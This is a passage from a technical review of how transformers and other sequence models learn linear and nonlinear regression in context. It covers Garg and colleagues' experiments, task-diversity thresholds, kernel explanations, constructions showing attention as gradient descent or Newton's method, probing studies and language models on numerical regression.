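The error is scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. With fewer than 20 examples, the prompt does not determine all 20 weights, and even the best predictor has an expected error of $1-k/20$ after $k$ examples. With 20 or more examples, least squares is exact. The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares throughout, reaching 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

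Two simpler methods did far worse. One averages the outputs of the nearest inputs, which is a crude version of the local averaging in softmax attention. The other estimates the weights as $\hat w=\frac1k\sum_i y_ix_i$. A linear attention layer that stores the prompt's input-output pairs computes the same estimate, up to a constant factor. Even with the best constant factor, the estimate's expected error for Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions is $(d+1)/(k+d+1)$. With 40 examples, the error is 0.34, more than 500 times the transformer's. The trained network must therefore correct for the correlations between inputs somehow.

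The network could not have reached this accuracy by recalling the most similar function from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that the closest of 32 million random weight vectors would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 different weight vectors, and its error was close to the original network's. The closest of those 10,000 vectors would give an error of 0.5. A suitable combination of stored vectors could reproduce any new function, but finding that combination is itself a regression problem.

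Two methods can make similar errors while computing different functions, so Garg and colleagues also held the examples fixed and measured how the transformer's answer changed with the query. The answer changed fastest in almost exactly the direction of the least-squares weight vector, even when there were too few examples to determine $w$.

### Shifted inputs and noisy outputs

The same network then received prompts unlike those it had trained on. The table gives its error after 40 examples. Exact least squares would have an error of 0 in every row.

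| Change to the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Examples in one orthant, query usually in another | 0.004 |
| Function's weights divided by 3 | 0.0012 |
| Function's weights multiplied by 3 | 0.028 |
| Inputs divided by 3 | 0.30 |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |

An orthant is a region in which every coordinate keeps the same sign. The examples in that test all lie on one side of the query, which gives local averaging a large bias, so the small error is good evidence that the network does not use local averaging. The results for rescaled inputs are evidence that it does not use a general least-squares routine either, because the accuracy of such a routine would not depend on the units of the inputs. When the variance of the inputs in the $i$-th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$, the network matched least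 squares for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling.

When noise was added to the outputs, the network reproduced a weakness of least squares. At around 20 examples, least squares has just enough parameters to fit all the noise exactly, and its error rises before falling again. The transformer's error rose and fell in the same way. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty would have avoided the rise, but the training prompts contained no noise, so training did not favor learning such a penalty.

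### Sparse functions, decision trees and neural networks

Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each of three other task classes, all with 20 input variables. The sparse linear functions depend on only 3 of the 20. The decision trees check the sign of one variable at each of four steps, then return one of 16 values. The neural networks have two layers and 100 hidden units.

| Task class | Examples | Transformer's error | Errors of other methods |
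|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62, least squares 0.75 |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08, least squares 0.50 |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy tree learning 0.80, XGBoost 0.62 |
| Neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | Same kind of network, trained on the examples, 0.17 |

Lasso is least squares with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. It has no closed formula and normally needs many iterations, whereas the transformer matches it in a single pass through 12 layers. XGBoost, a widely used program, combines many small decision trees. (The least-squares errors in the table are expected values, again $1-k/20$.)

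The transformer's large lead on decision trees comes partly from its training trees, which all had the same depth and split each variable at zero. XGBoost had to find the splitting points from 100 examples. Given only the signs of the inputs, XGBoost halved its error to 0.31, still well above the transformer's 0.12. Garg and colleagues raise the possibility of extracting a new tree-learning algorithm from the trained network.

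The transformer trained on neural networks handled a linear target much as a neural network would, because nothing in its training had made linear functions likely. After 20 examples its error was 0.34, compared with 0.37 for a neural network fitted to the same examples and zero for least squares.

### A general method or the right prior

These results leave two explanations for why a transformer matches least squares or ridge regression. It may have learned a general method for fitting linear functions, or it may have learned which functions are common in training and how to weight each one by how well it fits the examples.

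The second explanation of in-context learning is Bayesian. Training minimises the average squared error, and the prediction that does this is the average of all possible outputs, weighted by their probability given the examples. Those probabilities depend on the prior, which is the distribution of functions in the training prompts. For Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, the weighted average is exactly the ridge regression prediction. Any network that minimises the training error on such prompts will therefore match ridge regression, whatever it computes internally, so the match is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

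Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated them by limiting the training tasks. They drew a pool of $M$ weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution once, and then used only these vectors for all training prompts. The inputs and the noise were still new each time. For this pool, the optimal predictor is no longer ridge regression but an average over the $M$ training vectors, which they call dMMSE:

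$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\,w^{(m)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m},\qquad p_m=\exp\Big(\!-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(m)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The formula resembles softmax attention, except that it averages stored tasks instead of stored values.

Suppose the pool contains only the slopes −1 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. Slope 1 fits these points badly, but slope −1 fits them far worse, so dMMSE puts almost all the weight on 1 and predicts 3 at $x=3$. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 estimates a slope of 1.90 and predicts 5.7, close to the correct 6. More examples would bring ridge regression closer to the truth, but dMMSE can never estimate a slope above 1. The two predictors therefore disagree most on new tasks, so the transformer's answers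 on those tasks show which predictor it resembles.

### The task-diversity threshold

In the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the functions had 8 variables, the prompts had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE, nearly optimal on the training tasks but poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew further, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression, and it did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

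Raventós and colleagues located a threshold in the number of tasks by training on more prompts without adding tasks. For pools between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra training brought the network closer to dMMSE, as expected, since dMMSE has the lowest possible training error. With 32,768 tasks or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression instead. The threshold was the same whether the additional prompts came from larger batches or more training steps.

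Above the threshold, the network settles on a solution that works on new tasks, even though it could have achieved a lower training error. dMMSE and ridge regression were still clearly different at 32,768 tasks, so the network was not matching ridge regression just because the two predictors had become similar. Raventós and colleagues also replaced each stored vector in dMMSE with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so a blurred memory of the pool does not explain the results either.

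The threshold also depends on the network and the problem. It roughly doubled with each doubling of the number of variables, from about $2^{14}$ tasks at 8 variables to $2^{16}$ at 32. The number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the threshold cannot be the point at which the training tasks cover that space. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, possibly because a small network is less able to memorise the pool. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

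Garg and colleagues found that 10,000 training functions of 20 variables were almost as good as an unlimited supply, but this does not necessarily mean that the threshold is much lower. The threshold is the point where the effect of additional training changes direction, and a network can have a low error on new tasks before that. The networks of Garg and colleagues also trained on a quarter as many prompts as the main model of Raventós and colleagues, so they had less opportunity to memorise the pool.

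"Non-Bayesian" in this work's title means that the transformer departs from the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the finite pool. Above the threshold, it still matches a Bayesian predictor whose prior is the whole Gaussian distribution from which the pool was drawn. Raventós and colleagues also drew pools from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Transformers trained on enough of these tasks approached the optimal predictor for Laplace tasks, which is not ridge regression. Both explanations are therefore partly right, since the network can fit functions it never trained on but does so using assumptions from its training distribution.

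None of this requires attention. Tong and Pehlevan found that perceptrons and MLP-Mixers also shifted from dMMSE to ridge regression as the pool of tasks grew, although the transformer needed somewhat fewer tasks to make the shift.

### Kernel regression on whole prompts

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) tests whether in-context learning requires a model to learn its own internal features, as perceptrons do. It uses kernel regression, a classical method that learns no features.

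The regression here is over prompts, not over the pairs inside one prompt. The method treats each of $n$ training prompts as one long vector $z^{(m)}$ and stores it with the correct answer $y^{(m)}$. For a new prompt $z$ it predicts

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}a_m\,K\big(z,z^{(m)}\big),\qquad a=(G+\delta I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ is a fixed measure of similarity between prompts, $G$ is the matrix of similarities between all training prompts, and $\delta$ is a ridge penalty.

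It is not obvious why comparing whole prompts should give the right answer for a new function. The explanation starts from the fact that common kernels learn simple polynomials of their input first and more complicated ones as the training data grows. When a prompt has many more examples than variables, and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the matrix that ridge regression has to invert is close to a multiple of the identity. The prediction is then approximately

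$$c\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

for some constant $c$. Each term multiplies an output, a coordinate of an input and a coordinate of the query, so this is a polynomial of degree three in the numbers of the prompt. A kernel can learn it from about $L^2d^2/2$ training prompts with $L$ examples each, according to Turnbull and Simon.

They show that the low-degree part of dMMSE, the predictor with the lowest training error, contains approximately the same polynomial. Its higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian. These terms vanish in an infinite Gaussian pool, but in a finite pool they pull the prediction towards the stored tasks.

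The kernel therefore learns in three phases. It first predicts from the average training task, then learns the polynomial that also works for new tasks, and finally memorises the pool of training tasks. On this account, the kernel succeeds on new tasks because it is still underfitting and has not yet reached dMMSE. This would explain why in-context learning sometimes appears during training and later fades, as other researchers reported in 2023.

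Turnbull and Simon observed all three phases in networks with a random, frozen first layer, which approximate a kernel with less computation. With functions of 4 variables and 8 training tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest after roughly a million prompts and rose again after about ten million. In another experiment, four tasks were enough for near-perfect predictions on new functions of 3 variables. These tasks had a mean of exactly zero and equal variance in all directions, and each prompt had 96 examples, so the polynomial was an unusually good approximation.

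The title's claim holds in the sense that a method without learned features can predict well on functions outside its training pool, but this does not mean that kernels match transformers. Garg and colleagues used the same polynomial estimate as a simple baseline. With 20 variables and 40 examples, its error was 0.34, while their transformer's was 0.0006. The experiments also made the task easier for the kernel. Most used a kernel designed for this problem, and in the main demonstration Turnbull and Simon adjusted the inputs in every prompt to remove correlations between coordinates. Those correlations are what make least squares differ from the simple sum. The experiments with actual kernels stopped at around 50,000 prompts, and for later stages they relied on theoretical curves and the frozen networks.

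The theory did make a successful prediction about transformers. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on several pools of 256 tasks, all with the same mean and covariance. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on an ordinary random pool began to memorise soonest. A symmetric pool with reduced kurtosis delayed memorisation, and the transformer trained on a pool with zero kurtosis kept predicting well on new tasks until training ended. Every pool had the same number of tasks, so a threshold stated only as a number of tasks is incomplete. Larger random pools may help because they resemble a Gaussian distribution more closely.

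It is less clear whether training on any finite pool of tasks eventually leads to memorisation, as the kernel theory implies. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for 2 million steps. For smaller pools, the distance to ridge regression fell to a minimum and then grew, and the number of steps needed to reach the minimum increased roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. With more than 1,024 tasks, the distance was still falling at the end of training, although this trend predicted that it would already have started to grow. They take this departure from the trend as evidence that the threshold is not due only to insufficient training. Memorisation could still begin much later, which no finite experiment can rule out.

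### Attention as a source of nonlinear features

The polynomial explains why a simple method can partly succeed on linear functions, but Garg's transformers also learned trees and neural networks. Linear attention with a feature map handles nonlinear functions by fitting a linear function of fixed features. For example, the features for a polynomial of degree $D$ in one variable are $v(x)=(1,x,x^2,\dots,x^D)$. In a deep network, earlier layers can compute the features instead.

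Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, construct a transformer in which attention does this. Its early layers replace the softmax by ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. With suitable position codes, an attention head can pick out two numbers in the sequence and multiply them exactly. Repeating this produces all the powers of every input, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of $D$. The last layer is linear attention and returns

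$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,v(x_i)^\top\Big)\Sigma^{-1}v(x_{\text{query}}),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E\big[v(x)v(x)^\top\big].$$

This is linear attention with the correction for correlated keys that the plain layer omits. The network stores this correction in its weights, based on the average over the training distribution, whereas least squares computes it from the examples in the prompt. Take a single feature $x$, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a target $y=ax$. The average of $x^2$ is 1/3, so the layer multiplies the average of $y_ix_i$ by 3. If the prompt contains the inputs 0.5 and −0.5, the layer estimates the slope as $0.75a$, whereas least squares would recover $a$ exactly from either of these noise-free points.

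With more examples, the average in the prompt approaches 1/3 and the error shrinks, if the inputs come from the training distribution. If the inputs range from −2 to 2 instead, the estimate approaches $4a$. Garg's linear transformer must adapt at least partly to the inputs in the prompt, because with this method, tripling the inputs would have made the estimated weights nine times too large and the error far higher than the measured 0.58.

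Hsu and colleagues prove a bound on the expected squared error of a network that minimises the training error on $N$ prompts. If the targets are exactly polynomials of the chosen degree, the bound is of order

$$\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{n\log(n^2N)}{N}}.$$

The first term comes from using the stored average instead of the actual examples. The second comes from having only $N$ training prompts, and it grows with the number of examples because the construction needs more attention heads for longer prompts. Ordinary transformers have a fixed number of heads, but in tests with polynomials of degree 4, networks with four heads showed much the same trends as networks whose number of heads increased with prompt length.

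In the same tests, networks with ReLU attention and a final linear layer had errors similar to those of networks with softmax attention, while networks with only linear attention improved less as the number of examples or training prompts increased. This fits the idea that nonlinear attention helps to build features, but it does not show that trained networks compute powers of their inputs. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) provides more direct evidence that transformers split the task into two steps. It constructs transformers that first compute a representation and then fit a linear function of it, and reports finding high-level mechanisms of this kind in trained transformers.

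Feedforward layers can also produce the features. Hsu and colleagues discuss earlier constructions that do this and use attention only for the final fit. They argue that using attention for the features is more efficient, because feedforward layers with ReLU can only approximate a product and need more depth for more accuracy. Their construction shows that attention is sufficient for nonlinear regression in context, but not that it is necessary.

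### Recurrent models

Recurrent models are a harder test of whether attention matters, because they must compress the examples into a memory of fixed size. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) repeated Garg's experiment with Mamba and its predecessor S4, comparing models of similar size at equal training compute. Mamba did as well as the transformer on linear functions, sparse linear functions and two-layer neural networks. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) also found that Mamba matched transformers on simple function classes.

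A variant with Mamba's overall structure but S4's fixed mixing performed almost as well as Mamba on linear functions. Its mixing step is equivalent to a convolution that does not depend on the input's content, so, like the perceptrons, it lies outside the regression framework for layers. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) analyses how Mamba, starting from random weights, learns to estimate $w$ from the examples.

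The architectures differed more on other tasks. Mamba was less accurate than the transformer on decision trees. It did better than the transformer when Park and colleagues replaced 90% of the pairs in a long prompt with copies of one dummy pair, but worse when they replaced half of the pairs with varied misleading ones.

The largest difference in Mamba's favour was on sparse parity. The inputs are ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. The model has to work out which two from the examples. A two-layer Mamba solved this task, while transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing, even after a million training steps. A transformer with a Mamba block as its first layer learned parity almost as efficiently as Mamba, so attention did not itself prevent learning.

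Mamba failed at a retrieval task in which the prompt contained 32 pairs of random vectors and the model had to return the partner of a given vector. Transformers did this easily, while Mamba's squared error stayed above 0.1 for vectors of length 1. Replacing two of Mamba's eight blocks with a combination of attention and Mamba greatly reduced the error.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with linear regression is that the two tasks require a model to store different amounts of information. Least squares needs only the sums of $y_ix_i$ and $x_ix_i^\top$, which for 20 variables contain 230 different numbers, no matter how many examples are in the prompt. Random pairs have no such summary, so 32 pairs of 20-dimensional vectors require 1,280 numbers, and each additional pair adds 40. Success at in-context linear regression is therefore weak evidence that a model can remember individual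 examples.

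## How the layers of a trained transformer compute the fit

Garg's transformer fits a new linear function in one pass through 12 layers, without changing its weights. Its answers are close to those of least squares, but many procedures can produce those answers. Researchers initially favoured gradient descent as the explanation, with each attention layer carrying out one step on the examples in the prompt.

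### A gradient step in one attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, wrote down weights that make a linear attention layer do exactly this. Each example is a single token with the input $x_i$ on top and the output $y_i$ below. The query token has $x_{\text{query}}$ on top and a zero below. In the simplest version, the key and query matrices keep the top part, and the value matrix keeps the bottom part with its sign reversed:

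$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer multiplies its output by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, and adds the result to the token. The bottom part of token $j$ therefore changes by

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i^\top x_j=-\Delta W\,x_j,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ix_i^\top.$$

The matrix $\Delta W$ is one gradient step of size $\eta$, starting from $W=0$, on the average squared error $\frac1{2N}\sum_i\lVert y_i-Wx_i\rVert^2$. Any linear attention layer takes such a step on its own keys and values. Here the keys are the inputs of the prompt's examples and the values are, up to sign, their outputs, so the layer claim and the model claim are about the same calculation.

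After the layer, the bottom part of each example token holds the residual $y_j-\Delta W x_j$, and the query token holds the negative of the prediction, whose sign the model flips at the end. A second layer with the same weights takes a gradient step on the residuals. This is the same as a second step on the original outputs, so a stack of $L$ identical layers takes $L$ steps.

With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.2, the first layer computes $1\cdot3+2\cdot4=11$ and multiplies it by $0.2/2$ to get a slope of 1.1. It then subtracts 1.1 times each token's input from the bottom part of that token.

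| | Bottom part at $x=1$ | Bottom part at $x=2$ | Bottom part at the query 3 | Slope | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −3.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 1.35 | 0.7 | −4.95 | 1.65 | 4.95 |
| After layer 3 | 1.08 | 0.15 | −5.78 | 1.93 | 5.78 |
| Least squares | 0.8 | −0.4 | −6.6 | 2.2 | 6.6 |

Each layer halves the remaining distance to the least-squares slope. A step size of 0.4 would have reached it in one layer, but the step size is fixed by the trained weights, and the best value depends on the inputs in the prompt. If both inputs double, the correct slope is 1.1, but with the same step size of 0.2 the slope alternates between 0 and 2.2 from layer to layer. A network that works this way would do badly on rescaled inputs, as Garg's network did.

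The construction also needs every example token to attend to all the others, but language models use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier positions. With the mask, the token for (1, 3) can correct itself only against its own output. As layers accumulate, the slope at the query settles at 2 instead of 2.2, and so fits the second example exactly. With the examples in the opposite order, it settles at 3. One pass of the delta rule produces the same slopes when each step fits the newest example exactly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, reports the general result that under a causal mask the construction amounts to online gradient descent, which makes one update per example. Because its step size does not shrink, it is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

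### What training finds

Weights can be constructed that make a transformer perform gradient descent, but training does not necessarily find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained attention-only networks on random linear functions and compared them with gradient descent at its best step size. They measured the predictions, how those predictions changed with the query, and the errors on inputs outside the training range. For a single layer of linear attention, the trained and constructed networks agreed closely on all three. Their weights were also similar enough that a blend of the two sets performed about as well as either.

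Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues explained the difference with a procedure they call GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

$$x_j\;\leftarrow\;x_j-\gamma\,S\,x_j,\qquad S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_ix_i^\top.$$

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the average squared input is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Gradient descent is slow here because a step size small enough to be stable in the strong direction makes little progress in the weak one. With $\gamma=0.5$, one layer changes the two averages to 0.25 and 0.09. This reduces their ratio from 10 to 2.8, which makes the problem easier for the next gradient step.

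### The best possible single layer

In 2023, three groups proved that the one-layer result was no accident. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered one layer of linear attention, noiseless linear functions with standard Gaussian weights, and Gaussian inputs with any covariance. They found the weights with the lowest possible training error. These weights carry out one gradient step, preconditioned by a fixed matrix. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and the prompt has $n$ examples, the matrix multiplies that direction by

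$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With many examples, this factor approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which fully corrects for unequal variances. With few examples, the second term makes the factor smaller. For two directions with variances 1 and 0.01, the full correction for the weak direction is a factor of 100. The optimal layer uses about 95 when prompts have 2,000 examples, but only about 16 when they have 20, because a larger factor would amplify the error that the strong direction adds in a small sample.

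For standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, the formula gives the estimate

$$\hat w=\frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i.$$

This is the simple sum, with its best constant, that did far worse than Garg's transformer on linear functions in the previous section. Training cannot make one linear attention layer do better on that task, so the transformer's much smaller error must come from its depth, its softmax or its feedforward layers.

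Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, reached the same conclusion for noisy outputs, and their proof shows why the layer implements only one step. The training error equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge regression solution, so training pushes the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression requires a matrix inverse, and linear attention can compute only sums of products, so the closest it can get is a suitably scaled gradient step.

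Mahankali and colleagues also considered training prompts with nonlinear targets, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem. A match with linear regression may therefore reflect what the architecture can express, regardless of the function that generated the data.

An optimum explains what a trained layer does only if training reaches it, which is not guaranteed here because the training error is a non-convex function of the weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that, for the same kind of layer, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to the optimum if the initial weights are small enough and have a suitable structure.

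All three proofs assume Gaussian inputs, one layer without softmax or feedforward parts, and tokens that already combine an input with its output. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) reports that several groups proved that training converges for one-layer softmax attention on linear regression, first with one head and then with several.

Results for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues required most of the weights to be zero, so that every layer has the form of a preconditioned gradient step. If the weights are also symmetric, an optimal two-layer network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they proved only that certain gradient methods, including GD++, are critical points, where the training error has zero slope but may not be at its minimum. In their three-layer experiments,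 the error at such points was close to zero, which suggests that these points may be optimal.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that full transformers converge too fast for gradient descent. They compared them with iterative Newton, a second-order method, which means that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. For least squares the curvature is the matrix $S=X^\top X$, and the method improves an estimate $M$ of its inverse:

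$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad \hat w_k=M_kX^\top y.$$

In the example above, $S=5$ and $X^\top y=11$. Newton's iteration, starting from $M_0=0.1$, gives slopes of 1.1, 1.65, 2.06 and 2.19. Gradient descent halves the distance to 2.2 at every step, whereas each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the distance that remains, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. In general, $k$ Newton iterations starting from a multiple of the identity give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps with the corresponding step size.

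The difference is largest for ill-conditioned data, where the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, gradient descent with a safe step size needs about 460 steps to bring the error in the direction of smallest curvature below 1% of its starting value, while Newton's iteration needs nine.

Fu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2-type network as Garg on noiseless linear functions. They fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get a prediction from it, then looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps that best matched each layer. To measure similarity, they compared the errors that two methods made along a prompt. They also compared the methods' implied weight vectors, which they obtained by fitting a linear function to each method's predictions at many queries.

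From about the third to the eighth layer, each layer made as much progress as roughly three Newton iterations. By the identity above, three iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight, and Fu and colleagues found single layers that made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Ill-conditioned inputs barely slowed the transformer down. The last layers improved more slowly, possibly because the error was already so small that reducing it further would barely have lowered the training loss. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations with $k$ layers plus a fixed number of extra ones, so the architecture is capable of this speed.

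These results rule out plain gradient descent with one step per layer for this network. They do not conflict with the one-layer theorems, which concern a weaker kind of network, and they do not rule out modified gradient methods. Fu and colleagues note that a later study, from 2024, found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges as fast as Newton's method. GD++ also corrects for curvature. The dispute over first- and second-order methods has therefore narrowed. Deep transformers use information about curvature, but it is less clear in what form.

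A network's predictions alone cannot show which method its layers use. All of these methods converge to least squares, so a network that has nearly converged resembles all of them. Before convergence, 3 Newton iterations and 8 gradient steps can give identical answers. Comparing successive layers helps by showing how fast the predictions converge, but several methods can converge at the same speed. The readouts also add some uncertainty, because a readout trained on the fifth layer finds the best linear prediction available there, which the sixth layer may not use.

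### Probing for the regression weights

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, had looked for the parts of an algorithm inside the network. They first proved that transformers can implement both one gradient step on an example and one update of recursive least squares. For inputs of dimension $d$, both need only a fixed number of layers, but the size of the token vectors must be of order $d$ for the gradient step and $d^2$ for the recursive update, which has to store a matrix.

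They then trained transformers on functions of eight variables. On noiseless data, a 16-layer network closely matched ordinary least squares in both its predictions and its implied weights. It agreed much less with a single gradient step, one pass of online gradient descent or nearest neighbours. The algorithm a network matched best depended on the noise and the network's size. Only small networks resembled gradient descent, while wide and deep ones approached the Bayes-optimal predictor. The later results on convergence speed fit this pattern, since a shallow network has too few layers to get far beyond the first steps of the fit.

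Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors. The probes could recover the regression weights and the moment vector $X^\top y$ from the late layers, but only if they were nonlinear. This supports the idea that the network explicitly estimates the function instead of going directly from examples to an answer.

Probes that recover the weight vector and $X^\top y$ from the network's activations do not favour one algorithm, because gradient descent, Newton's method and recursive least squares all compute a weight vector, and $X^\top y$ appears in the least-squares formula. A probe can also recover information that the network never uses. Akyürek and colleagues call the probing evidence preliminary. A stronger test would overwrite the encoded weights and check whether the network's predictions change as they would under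 the proposed algorithm.

### Objections from language models

The results so far are for networks trained only on regression prompts. Some researchers have claimed that ordinary language models also learn from prompts by implicit fine-tuning, as if gradient descent had adjusted their weights to the examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) challenged this claim in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, with evidence mostly from LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released the same year.

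Shen and colleagues objected that the gradient-descent construction does not resemble a real model, because its key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all token vectors, and the matrices along with them, leaves the computation unchanged but fills the matrices with nonzero entries. They also asked how fixed weights could contain the number of examples, which the construction must divide by. Softmax attention partly answers this, since it divides by the sum of its unnormalized attention weights.

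The observation about training is harder to answer. In GPT-J, an older open model, the weights kept changing during training while the ability to learn from prompts stayed about the same. An explanation that applies to one special setting of the weights would have to extend to a whole family of settings.

The order of the examples provided a more direct test. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight news classification examples in ten orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time. This counts against full-batch gradient descent, but not against every construction based on gradients. For example, under a causal mask, the two-example construction above gives a slope of 2 or 3 depending on the order.

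Finally, they compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples, in four classification tasks. They updated either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. Fine-tuning was usually less accurate than prompting. With eight examples it reached 42% on news topics and 49% on film reviews, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. The ten most probable output tokens also overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between either prompt and a fine-tuned model.

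Shen and colleagues report a weakness in their comparison of output tokens. Most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also had little overlap, so low overlap cannot show that two models learned by different algorithms. The accuracy results are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that prompting LLaMA with examples has the same effect as fine-tuning it on them. A language model might still contain a small regression routine that nobody has located.

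Recent reviews reach much the same conclusion. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as a hypothesis, and notes that studies of standard transformers have mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs. *Beyond the Black Box* calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question.

### Language models on numerical regression

Researchers can still test the model claim by giving a language model numerical examples as text. By 2024, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could outperform some classical methods on certain nonlinear functions, even though language models split numbers into discrete tokens and their training loss does not directly reward a wrong number for being close to the right one. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a study of tropical cyclone forecasts, lists this among the known limitations.

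Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, using random functions of one to four variables drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each process has a kernel, which sets how strongly a function's values at two inputs are related. If the kernel and the noise variance are known, the best predictor is Gaussian process regression. Turnbull and Simon applied the same kernel method to whole prompts, but here it is fitted to the examples inside one prompt, with a ridge penalty equal to the noise variance.

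Three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each received up to 49 noisy examples. As the number of examples grew, their errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

All the models also did much better than copying the output of the nearest example, but this is a low bar. The functions and the noise both have variance 0.001, so always answering zero gives an average absolute error of about 0.036. Copying the nearest example can never do better than that, because the example has noise of its own. Perfect knowledge of the function would still leave an error of 0.025, so the comparison with Gaussian process regression is the informative one. Even Gaussian process regression did not always give a true lower limit. For quickly varying functions, the language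 model had a lower error after a few examples, which is impossible on average against a correctly specified Gaussian process.

Akata and colleagues also asked which kernel best explained the models' answers. For functions of one variable, the answers were most probable under a kernel for rough functions, even when the true function was smooth. But the same analysis also picked a rough kernel when the answers came from an actual Gaussian process with a smooth one, because rough kernels allow a wider range of answers. After a correction for this, the models' answers fitted smooth kernels better in some cases, though the models still favoured functions that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on smooth functions brought the models' errors closer to the reference. A language model can thus act like a regression method whose assumptions come from training, but it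 is uncertain what those assumptions are.

### When variable names carry information

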